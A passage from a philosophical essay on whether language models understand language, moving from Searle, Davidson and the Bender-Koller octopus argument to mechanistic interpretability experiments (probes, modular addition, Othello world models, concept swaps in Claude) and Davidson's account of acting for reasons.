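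A complete account of a person's nerve cells might also explain what the person does without mentioning thoughts, and nobody would conclude that the person had none. Searle dismisses a similar objection by saying that he is asking only what we attribute to other people when we say they have minds, not how we know that they have them. He can't use that answer here, because this passage is about what we would have reason to attribute to the robot if we knew more. His better answer is that we already know that brains produce minds, but we don't know that programs do.

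Hauser argues that any test for thinking must be one we can show that people pass. He suspects that Searle's test doesn't meet this requirement. If a calculator's symbols mean something to us and nothing to the calculator, and no behaviour could reveal the difference, then Searle seems to be talking about what it is like to be the calculator. But we can't observe what it is like to be another person either.

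### Where Searle and Davidson part

Searle and Davidson agree that form does not determine meaning, but Davidson adds that this gap "does not prove that a device that realizes that program can't have a semantics". A device that runs a program may think, but Searle denies that running the program could be what makes it think.

Strictly speaking, Searle and Davidson could both be right. Searle accepts that a digital computer can think if the term covers anything we can correctly describe as running a program, because he believes that brains fit this description. But he denies that running a program is enough for thought, as would Davidson, who thinks that thought requires a history.

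Davidson and Searle disagree about what else a device would need in order to mean something by its words. Davidson thinks that a robot that learned to use the word "dog" over several years among dogs and people could come to mean dog by it. Searle's answer to the Yale group implies that the robot could not, if it only manipulated formal symbols between its camera and its voice. He thinks it would need causal powers equal to the brain's. He allows that other materials might have these powers, and compares this to the empirical question of whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But chemists can check for photosynthesis by measuring what a plant takes in and gives off. If even perfect behaviour is no sign of intentionality in a machine with a program, it is hard to see what scientists would measure to check for it.

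Davidson also has an answer to Searle's example of the man inside the robot. He says he would not change his opinion of people's thoughts if he learned that each of us contains billions of tiny intelligent creatures whose actions add up to ours. Presumably these creatures would know nothing about our conversations, so for Davidson, a part's ignorance is no evidence that the whole lacks understanding. He would stop crediting an artificial man with thought if he learned that somebody was operating it by radio, but that operator, unlike the man in Searle's robot, decides what the artificial man says.

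### "It only predicts the next word"

Searle wrote about programs that people had designed line by line. Sceptics now make similar arguments about language models, whose detailed procedures nobody designed. Keller and Eisenmann quote David Leslie, who says that these models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings" according to how likely they are to occur together, and concludes that they lack semantics. Others say that a model is just multiplying matrices. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the field "remains deeply divided" about whether models understand language.

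Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, sort these arguments in two ways. Some are meant to show that a mental explanation of a model's behaviour is superfluous because something else fully explains the behaviour. Others are meant to show that a mental explanation is ruled out because the model lacks something the mental state requires. Either kind can appeal to how developers trained the model or to how it works now.

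| | Mental explanation is superfluous | Mental explanation is excluded |
|---|---|---|
| From training | The model reports feelings because its training text is full of such reports | Understanding comes only from communicating with others, and the model learned from text alone |
| From mechanism | Successful prediction of the next word fully explains an apparent assertion, so we need not suppose a belief | Multiplying matrices involves no body, and only something with a body can feel pain |

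Grzankowski and colleagues name the Chinese Room as the classic source of superfluity arguments about computers. Searle does make such an argument when he calls the robot's mind an "unnecessary" hypothesis, but he also intends his premises about syntax and semantics to rule out a mind.

A superfluity argument succeeds only if the mechanical explanation is better than the mental one and competes with it, so that accepting the mechanical explanation means rejecting the mental one.

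Many arguments fail the first condition. If a woman raises her hand to ask a question, a neuroscientist can explain the movement by nerve signals, but her wish to ask it also explains the movement. Someone who says that matrix multiplication leaves no room for beliefs must either accept that nerve signals leave no room for them in people, or explain why the two cases differ.

The argument that a program "was trained to predict the next word" has a similar weakness, because predicting a word can require almost anything. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of a text that says that all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, "therefore Socrates is". Completing it requires drawing a conclusion. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, notes to a public lecture, Williamson (2026) uses a page from a geometry textbook that breaks off in the middle of a proof. A mathematician can see at a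 glance that the missing symbol stands for some point, but only a reader who follows the geometry can be almost certain which one.

Williamson also describes a much simpler predictor, which the mathematician Claude Shannon used in 1948. Shannon opened a book at random, read until he found the last word he had written, and copied down the word after it, then did the same with another book. The result begins "The head and in frontal attack on an English writer". Nobody would say that this procedure understands English. But "it only predicts the next word" is as true of this procedure as of a model that can finish the proof, so we can't use that description to decide whether either of them understands.

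Williamson says that a system which is very good at predicting the next word "necessarily has some sort of understanding". That is too strong, because Block's lookup machine could predict just as well without understanding anything if every continuation were stored in it in advance. Keller and Eisenmann argue more carefully that a simple objective does not imply simple processing. Evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, but it produced animals that defend territories and form friendships. This shows only that training for prediction could produce understanding.

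The phrase also describes current models poorly. Lin (2026) says in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that it confuses the first stage of training with the finished system. Later training on instructions and human ratings changes the same weights rather than adding a filter on top of an unchanged predictor. A finished model still produces a probability for each possible next word, but these probabilities reflect which answers the developers rewarded as well as what a person would likely have written.

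### One answer, three explanations

Sceptics usually say that their explanation is better because it is simpler. Why suppose that a model has beliefs if arithmetic is enough? Grzankowski and colleagues reply that simplicity decides between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good, and that the sceptics' explanations are uninformative. They mention the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with young children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it? Suppose a language model answers "in the basket". There are at least three ways to explain this:

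- **Arithmetic.** The software turned the story into numbers and multiplied them by the model's weights, and "basket" came out as the most probable word.
- **Training objective.** Developers trained the model to predict text, and "basket" is how such stories usually continue.
- **Belief.** The model believes that Sally thinks the marble is still in the basket.

In a variant of the story, Sally watches through a window while Anne moves the marble. If the model keeps track of what Sally believes, it should answer "in the box". We can't predict a definite answer from the training objective, because so many published versions end with "basket" but a sensible writer would put "box" here.

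Grzankowski and colleagues are right that saying a model multiplies matrices predicts nothing, but doing the multiplication gives the model's probabilities for any story. However, that requires running the model again for every new story. Like Dennett's Martians, we could get every case right without noticing what the cases have in common. The belief explanation covers thousands of stories in one sentence, and we can use it before running the model on any of them.

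An explanation of a program's behaviour in terms of belief can also turn out to be false. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment by Tomer Ullman in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly said that she would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, the model often failed to recognise that her belief would be different. This is evidence that it was not tracking her beliefs. But other researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the story spelled out what a transparent bag lets people see, so the model may have lacked knowledge about bags rather than about beliefs. In a study by Michal Kosinski, an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. These models are old and their scores are little guide to current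 ones, but the experiments show how to test an explanation in terms of belief.

The training explanation can also be used to predict a model's behaviour if we add facts about the training text. In a well-known riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured son because "that boy is my son". The surgeon is his mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models still gave this answer when the riddle stated that the mother had died in the crash. Someone who knew how often the riddle appears online might have predicted this mistake, while someone who thought the models were following the story would not have. Grzankowski and colleagues would say that the prediction comes from the hypothesis that the model is matching a familiar pattern, since a model trained to predict words could be either matching patterns or following the story. I think they are right,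 but sceptics can still have a good explanation if they offer a specific hypothesis like this one instead of saying only that the model was trained to predict words.

A description that fits every language model also can't explain why models differ. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) found that three models with different training responded differently in the same experiment. It doesn't claim that any of them has beliefs, but it points out that all of them predict the next word, so no one could have inferred the differences from that fact.

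### The octopus under the sea

The best-known exclusion argument about language models comes from the linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation M between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents, so M consists of pairs (e, i). Understanding an expression e means recovering the intent i behind it. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, concerns an actual window. The training data of a text-only model contains many expressions but no intents. Bender and Koller conclude that such a model cannot learn which intents go with which expressions, however much text it is trained on.

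Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can still give a plausible reply, "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say such things. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, so it can't help. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it A's question.

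This argument from training easily meets the first condition, because if learning from text alone rules out understanding, then understanding can't explain anything that such a model does. The argument therefore depends on whether learning from text alone does rule out understanding. Grzankowski and colleagues ask of any argument of this kind whether the model really lacks the feature in question and whether understanding really requires it.

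Bender and Koller themselves say that whatever the octopus learns reflects A's and B's intents. If so, a good enough statistician might work out a fair amount about those intents from the messages. Grzankowski and colleagues think that language models plausibly learn to represent people's intentions and preferences in this way, especially when developers train them on human ratings. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, notes that the argument implicitly treats the octopus as analogous to a large language model. But the octopus overhears only two people, who have no reason to explain to each other what a stick is, while language models are trained on text that includes encyclopaedias, repair manuals and advice about bears.

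*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that statistical patterns in text can encode an implicit connection with the world, and cites evidence that the same structure appears in representations of images, sounds and brain activity. This makes it less plausible that text contains only form, but it doesn't settle what a model's words refer to, because two things can share a structure without either being about the other.

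The second question depends on how we define meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls Bender and Koller's proof convincing on some mainstream definitions but not on others. If meaning is a relation between language and something outside it, a system that deals with the world only through language can't grasp it. But people learn a lot about some things through language alone. Hauser, criticising a similar argument by the philosopher Fred Dretske, points out that someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red and that red is a colour. He thinks it absurd to conclude that most of the words in Helen Keller's books meant little or nothing to her. Keller could touch and smell things, however, so her case shows that a speaker can understand words with fewer connections to the world than Dretske required, but it leaves open whether a speaker could understand them with none.

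The man in Searle's Chinese Room always passes as someone who understands Chinese, but Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test. GPT-2 did fail. Later models have passed Turing's test, which counts against the prediction unless they would fail a harder test. Bender and Koller also define a language model as a system trained *only* to predict strings, which excludes models that have also learned from human ratings or from pictures. This definition protects their conclusion, but it also means the conclusion doesn't apply to most of the models that people now argue about.

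Their paper also contains a superfluity argument that works. BERT, an early language model from Google, had done surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao suspected that it was using certain words in the test as clues to the answers. They added versions of the questions with one part negated, so that these words no longer favoured either answer, and BERT's score fell to the level of guessing. Here the two explanations do conflict, because a model that picks answers by spotting tell-tale words is not weighing the arguments. The mechanical explanation is also better, since it predicts the drop in score. But showing this required a specific hypothesis about one model and one test.

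### The sceptics' best answer

Sceptics still have a strong case if they give up the claim that training on text makes understanding impossible. Thoughtful talk from a person is good evidence of thought. But developers trained language models to produce the kind of text that thoughtful people write, so we should expect such text from a model whether or not it thinks. Sceptics can also use this point to answer the comparison with nerve signals, because nobody designed the brain to reproduce the writings of creatures that already had minds. On this view, knowing about the training is a defeater, which removes much of our reason for believing that the model understands.

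The argument that training explains a model's output without any appeal to mental states is strongest for reports of feelings, which are common in human writing and easy to reproduce. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that in this case the training explanation plausibly does compete with the mental one. The argument is weaker when a model solves a problem whose solution nobody had written down, because imitation can explain why the solution looks like an expert's work but not why it is correct.

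For this reason Grzankowski and colleagues are more cautious about attributing consciousness to models than about attributing beliefs. Consciousness may require a great deal that models lack, while on some plausible theories a belief requires much less. On one such theory, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, believing that the marble is in the basket means having an inner state with that content and the usual effects of such a belief. A model would be multiplying matrices to predict the next word whether or not it had such a state.

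## What inspecting neural networks has shown about understanding

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, can look for the kind of inner states that Fodor's theory requires for belief. They need experiments to do this because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns.

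### From a pattern to a claim about content

When a network processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The activations change with the text, while the network's weights stay the same. To show that a pattern in the activations represents, for example, the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers usually take four steps.

First they find a pattern that tracks the bridge. One method is to train a probe, a small separate program that has to tell from the activations alone whether the text mentions the bridge. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates a score:

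score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights the probe has learned, and b is a constant. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with w = (1, −1) and b = −0.5. A text about the bridge that produced the activations (3, 1) would score 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and a text about bread that produced (1, 2) would score −1.5. A positive score means the probe has detected the bridge. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, and a single one may help represent dozens of different things, so researchers look for patterns across many of them.

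Next they test whether the pattern is specific to the Golden Gate Bridge, since it might respond to any bridge or famous landmark. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2024 on a pattern in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, and reached its highest values only for this bridge.

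A pattern can carry information that the network never uses, just as a tree's rings record past rainfall without helping the tree to grow. The probe may also compute the information itself instead of finding it in the network. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?* that many badly designed early probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from trained networks.

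So in the third step, researchers deliberately change the pattern. The fourth is to check whether the network's behaviour changes as the proposed content predicts. Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge pattern at ten times its normal maximum. Claude usually said it had no physical form when asked about it, but now it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Damaging a network at random would also change its answers, but would be unlikely to produce this one. The first two steps rely on Chalmers's principle about information, and the last two on his principle about use.

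### Adding by going round in circles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used such methods to work out the whole algorithm of a small network. The network had a single layer and learned addition modulo 113 from examples, without being given the rule. In this kind of addition, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13.

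The network suddenly switched from memorising to generalising, a change known as grokking. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose from low to nearly 100 per cent. This happened only when the training also penalised large weights, which worked against storing every answer separately.

The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. If a full circle is 113 steps, 55 is an angle of about 175 degrees and 71 is about 226. Together they make 401 degrees, which is one full turn and 41 degrees more, the angle for 13. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using formulas from school trigonometry, such as:

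cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The score is 1 when c is correct and lower otherwise. The number k says how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle. With k = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, so a slight error could tip the balance. A larger k separates neighbouring answers but gives high scores to some distant ones. The network solves this by adding up the scores from five circles with different values of k. Even two circles help, as this illustration with k = 1 and k = 25 shows:

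| Answer to 55 + 71 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 25 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.18 |
| 22 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.88 |

To confirm this account, Nanda and colleagues tested the network at different points in its training, disabling either the trigonometric parts, so that it had to rely on memory, or all the other parts, so that it had to calculate. They found that the trigonometric method had developed gradually while the network still seemed to be only memorising. Accuracy on new sums jumped later, as the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. Someone who saw only the network's answers would have thought it learned the method later than it did.

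Networks can learn different methods for modular addition. Researchers have nicknamed one the "clock" and another the "pizza", and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that one network can contain several algorithms at once. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different circuits carry out the same algorithm when described abstractly enough. Whether two networks add in the same way therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

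### A board inside a network

The adding network only had to learn a fixed rule. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network could keep track of a changing situation. They trained a small language model on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter many squares.

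The researchers never gave the network a board or the rules, but it learned to produce legal moves. According to Beckmann and Queloz, it still did so when the researchers left out of its training every game that opened with a particular move, about a quarter of all possible games.

Linear probes could not reliably classify a square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. More flexible probes, themselves small neural networks, misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent of squares. The researchers then changed the activations so that the probe would classify a black disc as white. After this change, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

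A flexible probe might have computed the position itself instead of reading it from the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed this worry by using probes that classified discs as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent) instead of "black" or "white". Even simple linear probes could then identify the contents of almost every square, and changing the patterns they found again changed the network's moves.

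The network does not rely on this inner board all the time. Towards the end of a game it seems to switch to simpler rules, perhaps because few moves are left. In 2024 Lin and colleagues also found that it uses many narrow rules, such as one that updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and the neighbouring squares are occupied in a certain way. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found very similar inner boards in several other language models.

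It is less clear what the inner board is about. The best-studied version of the network was trained on games that a computer generated by choosing legal moves at random. Nobody had played these games, and they involved no physical board or discs. If Davidson is right that the contents of thoughts depend on their causes, the causes of the network's states go back at most to the data in another program. The experiments show that these states have the structure of an Othello position and that the network uses them, but they don't show that it has any concept of a game.

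### Rules of thumb and orbits

Large language models, which learn many tasks, add in a less elegant way. Nikankin and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that the models they studied combine many simple rules rather than follow a single general procedure. Individual neurons respond to patterns, such as a result that lies in a certain range or ends in a certain digit, and each neuron strengthens the answers that fit. The correct answer ends up strongest because it fits many of these patterns.

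This is close to the imaginary device that added by rules of thumb in the discussion of Block. Beckmann and Queloz report that when the model Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the total at around 92 while another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. The rules are more than memorised answers, since they apply to sums the model has never met. (Claude describes its method differently when asked.)

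A system can also predict well without having learned the law that governs what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it could accurately predict where a planet would go next. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on the planets. This should have been easy if the network had already learned Newton's law. But the formula that best fit its predictions was not Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

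Vafa and colleagues tested the network's behavior after further training but did not examine its internals, so it might have contained something like Newton's law without using it in the new task. Still, the experiment shows that accurate predictions are not enough to conclude that a network has grasped a principle. Kepler could describe the planets' orbits long before anyone had a law of gravitation.

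### Replacing a spider with an ant

By 2026 researchers could carry out interventions like the ones on the Othello network in much larger models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied several of Anthropic's Claude models. They looked for patterns that the models are in a position to put into words, whether or not they do so. For each layer ℓ they calculated:

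J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

J is the average effect, over a thousand texts, that a tiny change in the layer's activations, h(ℓ), has on the final layer's activations at that point in the text or later. Since the final activations determine the next word, J can be used to find, for each word in the vocabulary, a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to say that word at some point.

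The researchers gave the models prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" patterns. For example, if the activations contained 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", they would change these to 0.2 and 3 and leave everything else alone. The model then answered 6 instead of 8.

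In 50 such two-step questions, researchers replaced the unstated concept with another chosen at random from the same category. This produced the predicted new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Exchanging the animals typically took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than exchanging the numbers, as it should if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has. If the "spider" pattern already contained some of the pattern for "8", so that exchanging the animals altered the answer directly, the two exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

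The word patterns make up only a small part of a model's activity. To find out how much they matter, the researchers identified each unspoken concept by another method and divided its pattern into a part made up of word patterns and a remainder, which was much larger. They then exchanged each part separately on 90 prompts:

| What the researchers exchanged | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
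| The word patterns themselves | 60% |
| The part of the concept made up of word patterns | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the word patterns held fixed | 6% |

A model can use the same internal pattern to answer different questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test with four questions about France's capital, language, continent and currency. When the pattern for "France" was replaced with the one for "China" in the same way for each question, the model answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the model had kept separate copies of the country for different questions, the change would have affected at most one answer. The method is less reliable in other cases. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the replacement produced the predicted answer 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. It worked least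 well for number words.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced its internal "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one. When asked, the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The "Spanish" pattern was present in all these tasks, and the model clearly used the fact that the text was in Spanish in each, but only some of the tasks depended on the pattern. A probe that detected the pattern could not have revealed this difference.

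Similarly, when the researchers disabled the most active word patterns altogether, the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on multi-step questions fell to nearly zero. It did better on mathematical problems if it could write out its working.

Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on the study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also led the work on addition modulo 113, reports reproducing the study's main findings in an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He also considers a different explanation for some of them. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general pattern for French things with one for capital cities and get "Paris"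 without identifying the country. If so, exchanging "France" in the middle layers should work about as well as exchanging "Paris". Exchanging the country worked considerably better in the Claude model that Gurnee and colleagues tested, but the two exchanges worked about equally well for some of Nanda's prompts in Qwen. Nanda is persuaded that models store intermediate results in this way, though not by every detail of the study.

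### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to distinguish three tiers of understanding. On their account, understanding something means grasping how its parts or instances are connected. At the first tier, a model connects different appearances of one thing, as people do with a concept. At the second, it connects concepts into facts and tracks how things change. At the third, it finds a principle that unifies many facts, so it no longer has to store them separately.

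The bridge pattern is good evidence for the first tier because it brings together names, descriptions and photographs and affects the model's output. The exchanges of "France" and "China" also support the first tier, and they support the second because the model connects whichever country is swapped in with the right capital and currency. The Othello network is better evidence of keeping track of change, though only in a tiny world where nothing is hidden.

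Only the network that adds modulo 113 clearly reaches the third tier, since it replaced thousands of separate sums with one method. The rules of thumb in larger models are an intermediate case. Gurnee and colleagues found that when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 reached the top in successive layers, in that order. This shows that the model takes the steps in the right order. But as Nanda says of this technique in general, it reveals what a model has stored, not how the model worked it out, so the 21 could have come from carrying, from circles or from a table.

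The adding network is the best example of a grasped principle, but a follower of Davidson would say it has no beliefs, because on Davidson's view a belief requires many others. The network has symbols for 113 numbers and nothing else. It has no concept of what counting is for or of what a mistake would be, and it would work just as well if its symbols stood for the teeth of a gear wheel. Large language models connect a vast number of concepts, but researchers have found less evidence that they unify what they know as the adding network does.

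Beckmann and Queloz describe these larger models as a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms that often work at the same time. In one example, a model contains a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument. But when told that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, the model is less likely to accept that some apples are institutions than it is to accept the conclusion of an equally valid argument about apples and fruit. This is because other mechanisms, which respond to how plausible the sentences are, outweigh the logical circuit. People are prone to similar mistakes, but Beckmann and Queloz think we are better at noticing our shortcuts and overriding them.

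The tiers also depend on how understanding is defined. Someone who thinks that understanding requires consciousness, or a history of dealing with the things one talks about, can accept all of these experiments and deny that they concern understanding. The experiments are stronger evidence against the claim that language models *only* reproduce surface statistics about words. It is hard to see how a table of which words follow which could contain a representation of "spider" when nobody had mentioned spiders, or how replacing that representation could lead to a different number.

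### One mechanism, several readings

All of this assumes that researchers have interpreted the mechanism correctly, but a mechanism can have more than one interpretation. Consider an electronic gate whose output voltage is high when both inputs are high and low otherwise. If high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes "and". If high voltage stands for "false", the same gate computes "or", because its output then stands for "true" unless both inputs stand for "false". Measuring the voltages more carefully would not help us choose between these interpretations.

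Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that neural networks have this problem too. In networks small enough to search thoroughly, they found that several different circuits could each reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could fit several different algorithms. Gurnee and colleagues encounter a mild form of the problem in much larger models. They have more word patterns than a layer has activations, so the same activations can be broken down into words in many ways. They choose a breakdown that uses few patterns, usually no more than 25, and call the exact limit somewhat arbitrary.

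A more serious difficulty is that the mapping researchers use to match a network's states with the steps of an algorithm can itself contain the knowledge they attribute to the network. A network with random weights might happen to produce a different pattern of activations for every Othello game. Someone could then write a codebook that pairs each pattern with the correct board position. We could use it to read the board perfectly from the network, but all the knowledge of Othello would be in the codebook.

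Interventions do not automatically expose a contrived mapping between an algorithm and a network, because the mapping also determines which activations the researchers change and how. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly general assumptions, a mapping with no limit on its complexity can match any algorithm to any network. In their experiments, such mappings passed the usual intervention test even on language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

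Researchers can reply by restricting which mappings they allow. A linear probe is too simple to contain a lookup table of Othello positions, so when it can read the whole board from the network, most of that information must already be organized there. The patterns in the Claude study are even less open to the objection, because Gurnee and colleagues calculated them from how the model's internal activity affects its output, rather than fitting them to the concepts they hoped to find.

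But a restriction assumes something about how networks store information, and if that assumption is wrong, it can rule out a correct interpretation. If researchers had allowed only linear probes for "black" and "white", they might have concluded that the Othello network did not represent the board. The patterns in the Claude study also leave out any concept that the model's vocabulary cannot express in a single token.

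Another safeguard is to test whether an interpretation predicts new cases. A correct account of an algorithm applies even to games that nobody has played, which a codebook limited to games its author has seen cannot do. Researchers ran a test of this sort when they changed "France" to "China" and got four suitable answers. The two programs that language models wrote from the Breakout network's weights passed a more thorough test, matching the network's move in every state tested. Successful predictions are weaker evidence if the researchers tried many interpretations and reported only the one that worked.

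We cannot use predictive success to choose between readings that give the same predictions in every case, as the "and" and "or" readings of the gate do. To choose between them, we need to know what the gate is connected to. If each input goes high when a detector senses smoke, and a high output sets off an alarm, the sensible reading is that the alarm sounds when both detectors sense smoke. The flight computer posed the same problem.

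Barez and colleagues still list the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open problems. So the research supports Davidson's view that reading a mechanism already takes interpretation. Researchers choose which concepts to look for, and the Othello board became easy to read only when they asked what the position looked like to the player about to move. They also rely on norms. The sequence 21, 42, 49 looks like reasoning to us because we know those are the correct steps. Someone who knew no arithmetic could record the same activations and see only three tokens becoming more prominent in turn.

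The labels on the patterns also depend on interpretation. Gurnee and colleagues call a pattern "spider" because it makes the model more likely to say "spider", so they assume that the model means something by the word and that they know what it means. If researchers applied the technique to the two identical models from the worlds of dogs and cogs, they would find the same pattern in both and label both "dog".

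The research gives less support to Davidson's claim that the only way to tell what a device thinks is to interpret its behaviour. Researchers assigned a content to an inner state, predicted what would happen if they changed that state, and were often right. They still needed behaviour, because they tested these predictions against the model's answers. But the answer "8" could have come from a memorised sentence about things that spin webs, and the experiment with the ant gave them a reason to think that the model had instead reached it through an inner state representing a spider.

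## Whether the workings show which reasons a system acted on

Different causes inside a model can produce the same answer, and Davidson noticed something similar in what people do. His account of the human case gives inner causes a much more important role than his essay on programs does.

### Having a reason and acting on it

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson imagines that you are poisoning a man called Charles. You want to save him pain, but you also want him out of the way, so you have two reasons to poison him. You may still be acting on only one of them, and Davidson adds that you may be wrong about which.

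For Davidson, a reason is a pair of attitudes. Someone who wants to light a room, and believes that flipping a switch will light it, has a reason to flip the switch. The pair shows why the action appealed to the person. But people can have a reason to do something and do it for a different reason, or for none. Davidson argued that when we say a woman flipped the switch because she wanted light, the word "because" adds that her reason caused her action.

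Most of the philosophers Davidson was arguing with thought this was a mistake. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of them held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. They thought that such explanations make sense of an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern. One of them, A. I. Melden, used the example of a driver who raises his arm before a turn. The driver knows that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is how to do it, so we understand the movement as a signal. Davidson replied that this gives the driver a reason to raise his arm but does not show that he raised it for that reason, since he might have been waving to a friend.

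Davidson admitted that his main argument was the lack of a good alternative. *Reasons for Action* (2011) offers a "minimal and formal" alternative, intended to give the agent's own reasons their proper place. Any such account still has to explain the difference between poisoning Charles out of mercy and poisoning him to get rid of him.

Behaviour often reveals this difference. If you put the poison away on hearing that Charles is no longer in pain, you were probably acting out of mercy. But suppose you poisoned him out of mercy, and would have poisoned him to be rid of him if you had felt none. Your behaviour would then look the same with or without the mercy. Davidson accepts in a later essay that something a person does by choice might have had another cause if the person had not chosen it. In such a case we would need to know what happened in you, and a record of your brain might help.

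Davidson comes close to saying this in "The Material Mind". His example is David Hume's admission that he could not reconcile two of his own theses. To identify the admission with a physical event, we must be sure that the event's causes include the states that were Hume's belief and his desire to reveal the problem. So when we explain an action by someone's reasons, we are partly making a claim about what went on inside that person, and an inspection could in principle refute it.

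### The climber's grip

A person's reason for doing something can also cause them to do it without being the reason for which they acted. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and caused it to loosen, but he did not loosen it intentionally.

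Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Sometimes the chain goes wrong outside the agent, where everyone can see. In an example from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong suggested that, for a killing to be intentional, events must roughly follow the course that the killer had reasoned out. This might explain why the pig case isn't an intentional killing, since the stampede was not part of the plan. It is less help with the climber, because the chain went wrong inside him, and what happened on the rope is just what he would have planned.

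Davidson despaired of saying in general how attitudes must cause an action if the person is to have acted on them. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the man he is holding on a rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it, and this so unnerves him that he loosens his grip without choosing to. An engineer who traced a causal path from a belief and a desire in a machine to its output could not conclude from this alone that the machine had acted on them, because the path might be like the climber's. We can still recognise some wrong paths without a definition of the right kind. If we learned that the climber's hand had gone into a spasm, for example, we would stop looking for his reasons for letting go.

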